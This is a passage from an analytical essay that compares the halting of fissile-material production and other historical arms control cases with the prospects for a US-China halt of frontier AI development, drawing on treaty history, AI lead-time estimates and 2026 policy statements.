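| Research reactors and medical isotopes | 2040 |

NNSA is already planning replacements, at an estimated cost of $140 billion through 2105. The contractor BWXT is to build a pilot plant in Erwin, Tennessee, which it expects to open around 2035. The plant would eventually make HEU for naval reactors. The government expects to need a larger plant from the 2050s, with a capacity of about 1.5 million SWU a year.

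None of this would end the halt in HEU production for weapons, because naval fuel is a different use. But it shows a government planning to resume production of a strategic material some 25 years before its stock runs out. A plant built for naval fuel would also restore the United States' ability to make weapons material. The halt would then depend only on policy and the large stock of weapons HEU.

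### Material once declared excess

Before restarting production, a state whose demand returns can also take back material it had promised not to use. In 2000 the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), each country pledged to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, mainly by burning it as reactor fuel.

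Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally left in October 2025. The 25 tonnes of plutonium it had pledged to keep out of military use is enough for about 8,300 warheads at 3 kilograms each. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Russia still has the plutonium because it has been fuelling its breeder reactors with civilian material instead. The 1997 agreement on production reactors, which bars another 15 tonnes from weapons, was apparently still in force at the start of 2025.

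Russia did not need the 25 tonnes for warheads, because the 88 tonnes of plutonium it already had for weapons were enough for more than 29,000. Leaving the agreement removed a restriction but met no obvious military need, and nobody has shown that Russia has put any of the 25 tonnes into new weapons.

The United States ended its own disposal programme in May 2025. It had planned to mix its surplus plutonium with other material and bury it in New Mexico, but now offers it to industry. In 1994 Gibbons called excess plutonium a liability. The new policy treats it as a possible fuel at a time when governments and technology companies want more nuclear power.

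This reversal shows that governments can change their minds about whether a material is surplus, though it was about energy and so is poor evidence that the United States wants the plutonium back for weapons. About 49 tonnes of American plutonium are not directly available for weapons, but most of that is still in weapon components. A later government could reclaim it far more easily than Russia could recover the 500 tonnes of HEU that American power stations burned.

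Russia and the United States both have huge surpluses, and neither kept to its disposal plans. The surpluses gave them little reason to make more plutonium, but did not force them to dispose of what they had. A production halt can last for decades even when the commitments made alongside it lapse.

### The states that never stopped

India, Pakistan and North Korea roughly fit the surplus explanation, since all three have small stocks and growing arsenals, but Israel is harder to explain. India's weapons plutonium would supply about 240 warheads at 3 kilograms each. The panel leaves out India's roughly 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium because India uses it to fuel its first breeder reactor. Pakistan's plutonium would supply about 200 warheads and its HEU about 220, though each estimate could be wrong by around a third. Estimates of North Korea's plutonium range from 40 kilograms, according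 to SIPRI, to 70, according to a 2023 South Korean defence paper, and estimates of its HEU vary far more. Israel's plutonium would supply about 290 warheads, roughly three times the 90 or so analysts usually estimate it has. If Israel is still making plutonium for weapons, a surplus has not been enough to stop it. But Israel confirms neither its arsenal nor its production, and it may be running its reactor to make tritium.

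Pakistan has stated its reasons most openly. In October 2023 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that a treaty covering only future production would be "a non-starter" because it would "perpetuate asymmetries", according to Hiroshima for Global Peace. Pakistan wants a treaty that also deals with existing stocks. Its position is close to the Soviet one of the 1960s, except that India, the rival whose lead it fears, is still producing too.

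Pakistan also complained that states with "so-called moratoria" keep modernising and enlarging their arsenals. The increase France announced in 2026 supports that complaint. A treaty ending production everywhere would have cut off Pakistan's supply of new material but still allowed France's increase.

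## Restraint on other weapons that states still valued

Fissile material may be a special case because it barely decays, so a state can build a surplus that lasts for generations. That is harder with weapons that rivals keep improving. If states have given up other weapons while they still wanted them, restraint doesn't always require a surplus.

### Theories of when arms control happens

The bleakest theory is the strategist Colin Gray's "arms control paradox", which holds that the more two states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons (*House of Cards*, 1992). *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) illustrates this with Britain and France. The United States could easily reach arms control agreements with either but doesn't need them. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, expects talks with Russia and China to fail because both want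 to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve.

Gray's theory is about hostility between states, while the surplus explanation is about how much a state values having more of a weapon. Both would be weakened if hostile states agreed to give up a weapon they still wanted. But Gray's claim becomes impossible to test if any agreement counts as unimportant simply because states reached it. A fair test has to judge a weapon's importance by what governments thought of it before they signed.

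States usually keep their treaties, which might seem to count against Gray. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that this may show only that the treaties demanded little. They compare states to school orchestras that make few mistakes because they choose easy music. What matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it:

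depth = arms without the treaty − arms the treaty allows

By this measure, a production halt by a state with a surplus has a depth of about zero. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) also did little to constrain either superpower. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

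Downs and colleagues accept that deep treaties can work, but think they need stronger punishments for cheating. In their model of a tariff agreement, threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even threatening to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on illustrative assumptions, but the model shows why the temptation to cheat can limit how much states agree to give up.

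Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, are more hopeful about valuable weapons. They start from the observation that an arms race is wasteful: both sides pay for weapons when they could have negotiated the same outcome without them. In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other watches for cheating. With simplified notation, the first state keeps its promise if:

δ × [*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] × *G* ≥ δ × *p* × *T* − *k*

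Here *p* is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given period, and *q* is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, *T* is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of making it. The discount factor δ reduces the value of future gains and losses.

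The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, because the model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known. If a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of detection before then, the chance of exposure is 55 percent. A more valuable weapon raises *T*, so the rival needs better monitoring to make cheating unattractive.

Inspections provide that monitoring, but they can also expose secrets that would help the rival in a war. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. They show that without it, the two states could always reach a deal, however valuable the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would get only the arms race it would have had anyway, so both sides would do better by keeping the agreement.

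This result contradicts the idea that states must wait until a weapon loses its value. But it assumes that weapons affect only how two rivals divide a fixed stake. The model would fit Russia's last plutonium reactors badly because they also heated cities, and a promise from the United States could not have replaced that heat.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude from the historical record, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering or instability it causes. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet states have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are more useful.

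CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) notes that chemical weapons still have some military value, since even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their breathing and vision. Most states have given them up anyway, partly because they expect an enemy to retaliate in kind. Restraint is easier when a weapon has little value, but fear of retaliation can also persuade a state to give up a useful one.

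### Six cases of restraint

A state may stop because it gains little from a weapon, or because stopping persuades a rival to stop too. If it expects to gain almost nothing by continuing with the weapon, it loses little by stopping alone. If it expects to gain substantially, it has reason to stop only when it expects to gain more from its rival's restraint than from continuing, and the rival will not stop otherwise.

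Nobody can measure *v* and *r* directly, but a state's reaction when its rival resumes gives a clue. A state that was restraining itself in exchange for its rival's restraint should resume too, while one that had given up little should keep restraining itself. The clue is imperfect, because a state can also keep its promise out of legal obligation or moral aversion.

| Case | What states gave up | What they got in return | How long it lasted |
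|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Most new battleships, and many already under construction | Limits on rival fleets | Until the end of 1936 |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | All tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | A pause in rivals' tests | Just under three years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | The American arsenal, then the right of all treaty members to have such weapons | Nothing at first, then promises without inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated |
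| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | The same limit on the rival | 30 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Destruction of the rival's missiles | 31 years |
| American anti-satellite moratorium, 2022 | Missile tests that destroy satellites | No matching pledge from Russia or China | Still in place in late 2024 |

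### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty is a strong counterexample to the surplus explanation. In 1922 most navies still treated the battleship as the main measure of sea power. The United States cancelled eleven unfinished battleships and battlecruisers and converted two more into aircraft carriers. Japan wanted a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one but settled for 60 percent. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

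According to CNAS, a main motive was to avoid a costly naval race. Each country needed battleships largely because its rivals had them, so limiting every country's fleet reduced the number each needed. The surplus explanation could still fit this case if the treaty itself made the cancelled ships surplus. But then states could create a surplus by agreement instead of waiting for one, which would remove the explanation's harshest implication.

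The United States may have given up less than its shipyard plans suggest. Congress was reluctant to pay for the whole programme. In a 1921 trial, American aircraft had also sunk a captured German battleship, which strengthened the case that battleships were becoming vulnerable. Without the treaty, the United States would probably have built more battleships than it did but fewer than it had planned.

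The powers chose to limit battleships because they could count them. Coe and Vaynman show that the British Admiralty, the United States and France all expected spies or ordinary observation to reveal a new battleship long before it was finished. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, since conscripts could fill out an army quickly and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production. Checking limits on either would have required inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

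The treaty's members did cheat. Downs and colleagues report that the two American carriers came to about 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000, and that one Japanese and one Italian cruiser exceeded their announced sizes by 20 percent. Their most dramatic example, the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, was almost twice as heavy as announced, but it did not violate the treaty, which had expired before Japan began building the ship in November 1937. The violations weakened the limits, but the signatories still built far fewer battleships than they had planned before 1922.

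Competition partly shifted to cruisers, because the treaty capped their size but not their number. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and after the limits expired the other powers began building battleships again. This suggests that they had still valued battleships and had held back because their rivals did.

### Missiles in Europe

The INF Treaty is also a counterexample, at least on the American side. NATO governments had accepted new American missiles in western Europe from 1983 despite huge protests, and some of the missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes. General Bernard Rogers, the alliance's military commander, objected to giving them up. The United States still destroyed 846 missiles, while the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846.

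The treaty did not require good relations. Vaynman writes in *Enemies in Agreement* that in September 1987, three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers still disagreed about whether the Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had reasons to doubt Reagan too. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty helped, because each side had earlier been sure the other would cheat, and political change made an agreement with strict inspections worth trying. That counts against Gray's paradox, although Gray could reply that Gorbachev had already made the Soviet Union less hostile.

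Inspections nearly prevented the agreement. The missiles were too small and mobile for satellites to track reliably. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the breakthrough came when the United States proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspection.

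Both sides had substitutes for the missiles they destroyed. They kept missiles on aircraft and ships, and their long-range missiles could hit many of the same targets. The treaty also let both sides keep the warheads and their plutonium. Downs and colleagues raise another doubt, that a changing Soviet system might have cut its forces without a treaty. This doubt is stronger for the strategic arms treaty of 1991, which the superpowers signed months before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1987 Soviet leaders still ran a working superpower and wanted to remove their rival's missiles.

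The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. It also wanted to match China, which had never joined. Russia proposed a moratorium on the same kinds of missile, but the United States refused. In November 2024 Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at Ukraine's Dnipro region. RSIS, a Singapore research school, suggests that a moratorium might have prevented the strike, but an unverified promise would probably not have restrained Russia more than a treaty with inspections had.

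### Nuclear tests

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, none of them had finished developing its weapons. American laboratories wanted lighter warheads for missiles and new designs for the battlefield. The United States had run 77 tests that year, more than in any earlier year, partly to learn as much as possible before the pause. The pause therefore hindered weapons development little at first, but hindered it more as designers came up with ideas they could not test.

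Public fear of radioactive fallout pressured all three governments to stop testing. Some of President Eisenhower's scientific advisers believed that a test ban would preserve an American lead, much as his diplomats later argued a cutoff would. Each government also had reason to stop because its rivals would no longer learn from tests either.

The agreement to suspend nuclear tests was weak. It had no inspectors, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it did not resume testing. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed within about two weeks. By the end of the year, the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests.

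That quick response is good evidence that American officials had still wanted to test. Moscow must have started preparing well before its announcement. According to RSIS, modern moratoria carry the same danger because a state could secretly prepare to test without breaking its promise, even though an explosion would reveal a violation. The pause shows that states can give up something they value without having a surplus, but it lasted only 34 months and gave a head start to the side that planned to end it.

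### Missile defence

The ABM Treaty is closer to the fissile pattern. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs resisted a cutoff partly because they might need material for missile-defence warheads. In 1972 the United States agreed not to build a nationwide defence. The treaty first allowed each side two defended sites and, after a 1974 amendment, only one.

The missile defences of the time did not work well enough to be worth much. An attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads, often for less than the defender would have to spend on interceptors. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, but shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

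The United States gave up the chance to develop something better, which Trachtenberg considers a serious loss. He argues that Moscow used the treaty to hold back American technology where the Soviet Union was behind. He says American officials expected the treaty to discourage Soviet missile building, but the largest build-up of missiles able to threaten American forces came afterwards. The treaty failed to prevent that build-up, but the timing doesn't show that the treaty caused it. Neither the treaty nor the interim agreement stopped either country from putting several warheads on each missile, a technology in which the United States led.

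That freedom is consistent with an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, which argues that US leaders favoured arms control when they expected to gain an advantage from it. They limited a defensive technology that worked poorly and kept an offensive one that worked well.

President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because he wanted defences against smaller nuclear states, such as North Korea. Russia had not built a nationwide system, so the treaty ended because American demand for defences had returned, not because a rival had broken its promise. The treaty probably required restraint in later decades, when the technology had improved, but it is weak evidence that in 1972 Washington gave up something it valued.

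### Biological weapons and satellites

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking other countries to do the same. The United States had a working arsenal, and trials in the Pacific had suggested that germs released into the air could infect people over a large area. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option. But the weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers also worried that cheap biological weapons would help smaller countries more than they helped a superpower.

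The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to its other members but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a much larger programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States did not restart its own offensive programme, although it had resumed nuclear testing after the Soviet tests of 1961. This suggests that American restraint on biological weapons had never depended on Soviet restraint. The legal ban and widespread disgust at these weapons also discouraged a restart, but the United States had given up little from the beginning because it had nuclear weapons.

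Moscow evidently valued biological weapons more than Washington did, and it continued its programme after publicly renouncing them under the Biological Weapons Convention. Coe and Vaynman would predict this when a state is strongly tempted to cheat and its rival cannot easily detect it. Neither superpower is therefore a good example of a state giving up biological weapons it still valued.

The United States gave up even less with its 2022 moratorium on anti-satellite tests. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in April, five months after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites and scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The United States had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008. It also had more satellites than any other country, and so the most to lose from further debris. The pledge did not cover other ways of attacking satellites or require the country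 to eliminate its missiles.

That December, 155 countries supported a UN resolution against such tests, but Russia and China voted against it. RSIS says no country objects in principle and attributes the resistance to reluctance to support an American initiative. Like Thatcher in 1989, governments had little reason to give something up in return for a concession that the country offering it would make anyway. Lamberth and Scharre describe a more mutual restraint during the Cold War, when the superpowers, without any formal agreement, held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons.

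### What a count of agreements can add

States sometimes give up weapons they still value, as they did under the battleship treaty, the test moratorium and the INF Treaty. In all three cases their rivals gave up the same thing, and all three arrangements eventually collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 that found a similar pattern in wartime, when one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

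Six cases cannot show how often such restraint happens, especially since five of them are famous partly because governments agreed on something. To calculate a rate, researchers would need a list of every occasion when states could have restrained a weapon, including the many when they never began talks. They would also need evidence of how much each government valued the weapon at the time.

In a recent survey, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how members could check compliance. The agreements came from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40 percent, or about 50 agreements, had no oversight at all. The 1990s produced 17 agreements with independent verification, and the following decade produced none.

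These figures show that states often sign agreements without inspections, so not every deal requires intrusive monitoring. But the figures only count formal provisions, so they do not show whether those agreements were shallow. A treaty may have no inspectors because members can see violations from outside, as with battleships, or because they care too little to check.

Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The burst of agreements around the end of the Cold War is consistent with that, but also with falling demand for weapons, since the superpowers were cutting their arsenals in the same years. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record what each side had planned to build before it signed.

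Even the number of agreements depends on the definition. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, including settlements that victors imposed on defeated countries, and finds that they are only somewhat more common than wars between states. A larger list would be a better starting point for estimating a rate, but it would still leave out agreements that states rejected or never proposed.

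## The case that no state will halt AI while capability looks valuable

Sceptics of an AI halt often draw their lesson from the bomb. A country that can already destroy every target it cares about has no use for more plutonium. But nobody can name a level of intelligence beyond which a smarter AI system would stop being useful. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nuclear states stopped making fissile material for weapons only when more of it was worth almost nothing to them.
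2. States treat every strategic technology this way.
3. More AI capability is worth a great deal to the leading states, and will continue to be.
4. Therefore no leading state will halt frontier AI.

The argument is valid, and the record supports its claim about fissile material fairly well, since no nuclear state clearly stopped making a material it still needed for weapons. The claim about every strategic technology is much weaker. States gave up battleships, nuclear tests and intermediate-range missiles that they still valued, because their rivals gave them up too. The argument therefore works best against a state halting alone. Ruling out a joint halt would also require an explanation of why rivals could not stop together.

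In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, considers a serious version of the proposal to slow AI, in which the few developers of the most capable systems slow down at agreed risk thresholds and each side verifies the other's compliance. He thinks it would fail because governments associate AI with survival and military advantage, and because neither Washington nor Beijing could confirm that the other had slowed down. Inspectors can visit a centrifuge plant, he argues, but AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world.

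Amir makes nuclear inspection sound easier than it is, as the doubts about China's Emeishan site show. AI also has a physical side, as McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, because governments can track the chips that developers use to train models, much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. But counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm, so Amir's doubt is strongest for progress that needs no new hardware.

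### Requirements that depend on a rival

A government that plans to build 1,000 warheads, each containing 3 kilograms of plutonium, needs 3 tonnes plus a reserve. That amount stays the same if a rival makes more plutonium, unless the government changes its plan. A state that wants to lead in AI has no fixed requirement, because what it needs depends on how good its rival's systems are.

Suppose two states have AI capabilities *A* and *B*, and want leads of *L₁* and *L₂* over each other. Each state's shortfall is the capability it wants minus the capability it has:

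first state's shortfall = *B* + *L₁* − *A*

second state's shortfall = *A* + *L₂* − *B*

The two shortfalls add up to *L₁* + *L₂* because the capabilities cancel out, so progress by either side leaves the total unchanged. If each state wants to be six months ahead, the total is always twelve months, so at least one of them always has a reason to continue. By contrast, both superpowers could have enough plutonium at once, because a stock large enough for retaliation was still useful even if the other side's was larger.

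In practice the difference is one of degree. Nuclear requirements also responded to rivals, as when the prospect of missile defence made American commanders want more warheads. On this reasoning, the AI race could end if one side accepted second place, for example if the United States wanted a six-month lead and China were content to be six months behind.

McNamara, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, found little sign of such contentment. Leaders often reason that a great power that falls behind in AI will soon lose its standing. Vladimir Putin has predicted that the power that leads in AI will eventually dominate the world, and has compared Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme. These statements are not evidence of spending, and McNamara doubts that Russia can keep up. But a government that believes them will find it hard to accept being second.

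### How long a lead lasts

A stock of plutonium keeps its value for generations, but a finished AI model, though it does not wear out, loses its advantage when competitors release a better one.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. After that, seventeen models led it in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

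Seven weeks is a poor measure of how fast a country would lose its lead. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts a change when a company's new model overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to o1 after 96 days, but the company led for 194 days in all. No Chinese model had reached the top. The rapid turnover came mainly from American companies overtaking one another, which would stop if Washington halted all of them at once.

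A government cares more about how far behind foreign developers are. Many of the closest competitors are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. In a comparison covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. It counted an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months.

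Four months is probably an underestimate. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies do not always release their best systems.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Using data from 2023 to late 2025, Epoch AI put them seven months behind American models on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Government testers have since disagreed about whether China is catching up. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and that the gap was widening. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the same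 model, and another from the Chinese company Z.ai, only four to seven months behind. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

| Lead | Estimated length | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Top model over all others | About seven weeks (median) | Epoch AI |
| Closed models over open ones, early 2026 | Four months, or six on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| American models over Chinese ones, 2023–25 | Seven months (average) | Epoch AI |
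| American models over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Eight months | The Decoder, from CAISI |
| Closed models over leading Chinese open ones | Four to seven months | NDTV, from Britain's AI Security Institute |

The British and American results may both be right. The British institute tested only cyber tasks, while CAISI also tested software development, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning.

If the United States stopped alone and China kept up its pace, China would catch up in about four to eight months on these figures. Stopping plutonium production did not put the United States at a comparable disadvantage. Moscow went on making plutonium for weapons for about six years after American reactors shut down, and the United States still had enough plutonium for every warhead it wanted.

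The estimate assumes that Chinese developers can advance without American progress. If they learn a good deal from American models, an American halt would slow them too. Losing a short lead also matters less than losing a long one, because a short lead would soon have disappeared anyway. It matters mainly if a few months' lead could bring a lasting advantage, for example through AI systems that speed up their own development. Governments that take this possibility seriously have the strongest reason to refuse a halt.

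### A technology with paying customers

The US government was the only buyer of American weapons plutonium, so demand ended once it had enough. AI companies have customers around the world, so even if armed forces decided their AI systems were good enough, businesses and hospitals might still want better ones.

The nearest nuclear parallel is Russia's last three plutonium reactors, which kept running because they heated nearby cities. AI has far more uses than a reactor. In written testimony to a congressional committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan said Chinese national programmes are promoting AI in areas including manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

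Private ownership adds another obstacle. McNamara notes that the American armed forces depend on civilian innovation much more than they did during the Cold War, and that strict safety rules could slow the companies that American leadership relies on. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, five large cloud-computing companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Having so few owners to regulate makes a halt easier for a government to enforce, but those owners have a lot to lose and the means to lobby against it.

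Still, lost revenue is a stronger argument against banning AI than against halting development of more capable models, because companies could keep selling the models they already have during a halt. They would lose the extra income that better models might have brought, but save the cost of training them. If the halt applied to every competitor, customers would have nothing better to switch to, but a company that halted alone could lose customers to competitors' better models.

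Revenue has not stopped the US government from intervening, either. In June 2026, Amir writes, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend its most capable systems. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The order was not an AI halt, because it interrupted the use of finished models but not development. But it does show that the government was willing to disrupt a valuable commercial service.

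### What Washington and Beijing say

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed, but neither of the two leading governments did.

President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and told him that the United States must beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that on 26 September, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of "at least a year". The lead he claimed is longer than any of the recent estimates in the table.

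A country that is ahead may want a freeze that preserves its lead, as Eisenhower's diplomats did. Trump's refusal makes more sense if he expects the American lead to grow, as CAISI's results suggest it will. If the British results are a better guide, the United States would gain more from a joint halt now than from one later.

Two days after Amodei spoke, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development" without explicitly accepting or rejecting a slowdown. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown either.

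Beijing takes the danger of losing control of AI more seriously than Trump does, at least in public. Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator has updated its safety framework, which calls for monitoring whether AI could advance beyond human control. Xi said at the Washington summit that AI's development must be "always under human control". Neither the framework nor Xi's remark commits China to a slower pace. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. The claim about China is Trump's own account, and it went further than Guo had.

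China's response is hard to interpret because Beijing was responding to calls for both a slowdown and tighter curbs on Chinese developers, and it may have objected to either or both. The Soviet refusals of a cutoff in the 1960s are similarly ambiguous. A proposal for a slowdown on equal terms would test Chinese intentions better, though a state that is behind would still have reason to distrust a freeze.

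The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged the American government to discuss the pace of AI development with Beijing before Xi's visit. It admitted that nobody knew how either side would respond, but thought it more foolish not to find out. The summit instead produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

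The Shenzhen agreement limits how armed forces use AI but leaves them free to seek more capable systems. Following it probably requires little sacrifice, since commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. Amir recommends such rules because each side benefits from following them whatever the other does. That makes the agreement shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure, so it is poor evidence that either government would give up capability it wanted.

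### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the systems it was building. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

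The change is strong evidence that competition makes it hard for one company to stop alone. Anthropic has warned about the dangers of AI more than most of its competitors, so one might have expected it to give up more in order to stop. Its new condition would also be hard to meet in a market where another model usually overtakes the top one within weeks.

But Anthropic later proposed a pause on different terms. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe it as a conditional suspension, with effective verification, by leading laboratories in several countries at once. Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The Fudan researchers infer that both the United States and China would have to take part.

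Anthropic's position is therefore close to that of the navies in 1922, which valued battleships but agreed to build fewer if their rivals did too. Its conduct supports the claim that nobody will stop alone, but counts somewhat against the claim that nobody will stop at all while capability is valuable. A company's willingness to accept a joint pause doesn't show that a government would accept one. But a government, unlike a company, can stop all domestic developers together, and would then have to worry only about foreign rivals, which on current estimates are months behind.

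### Could existing AI be enough?

The main objection to this argument is that governments may not want ever more capable general systems. They could decide that existing models, together with tools built for particular jobs, already do what they need. More capability would then be worth little to them, just as more plutonium was worth little to the United States in 1988.

China is the best candidate. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. If Chan is right, Beijing may care more about putting good models into factories than about having the best model.

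For some jobs, such as reading X-rays, a more intelligent program adds little once the existing one is as accurate as the images allow. In competitive uses such as network security, defenders need AI good enough to stop the attacks they face, so they may need better AI as attackers improve theirs. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence. A government could be satisfied with the AI in its hospitals and still want much better systems for its cyber forces.

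Chinese developers have not stopped improving their models. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, a score of 133, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, almost 152. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes China as having spent the year closing the gap and betting on open-source models. A policy of spreading AI through the economy gives developers a reason to keep improving it, because better models can do more jobs. China may also be behind because it lacks chips rather than ambition. If it stayed behind after getting all the chips it wanted, that would be much better evidence that it was content to be behind.

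Falling marginal value would show up in what buyers and governments do:

- Customers would keep older or cheaper models when better ones appeared, and the premium for the best model would shrink.
- Governments would spend more on adopting AI and less on training more capable systems.
- Armed forces would set requirements that existing models already met.
- A state would let a rival overtake it without trying to catch up.

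Evidence of this kind is thin. China's adoption programmes fit half of the second sign, but there is no good evidence that Beijing is cutting back on more capable models. Wide use of open models could mean that customers place little value on the last few months of progress, or that they want a lower price or the freedom to modify the software.

Measured AI capability shows no sign of levelling off. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In an April 2026 report, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied. On Epoch's capability index, as charted by Globaia, the best model scored 174 in November 2026, up from 122 for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch revises the whole index as it adds tests, so a difference of a few points means little, but a 52-point rise is far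 too large for revisions to explain.

However, these scores measure what AI can do, not how valuable further gains would be. Similarly, American plutonium output in the mid-1980s did not show that a glut was coming. Government behavior is better evidence that AI capability remains valuable. Trump refuses to slow AI development, and the US government restricts chip sales to China. Those restrictions make sense only if the government thinks that more capable AI in Chinese hands would matter.

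There is therefore good evidence that more capability is valuable for now, but the claim that it always will be is a forecast. In the 1980s, American officials took about four years to go from treating plutonium as scarce to calling it plentiful. Governments could likewise come to want less from AI while the models were still improving.

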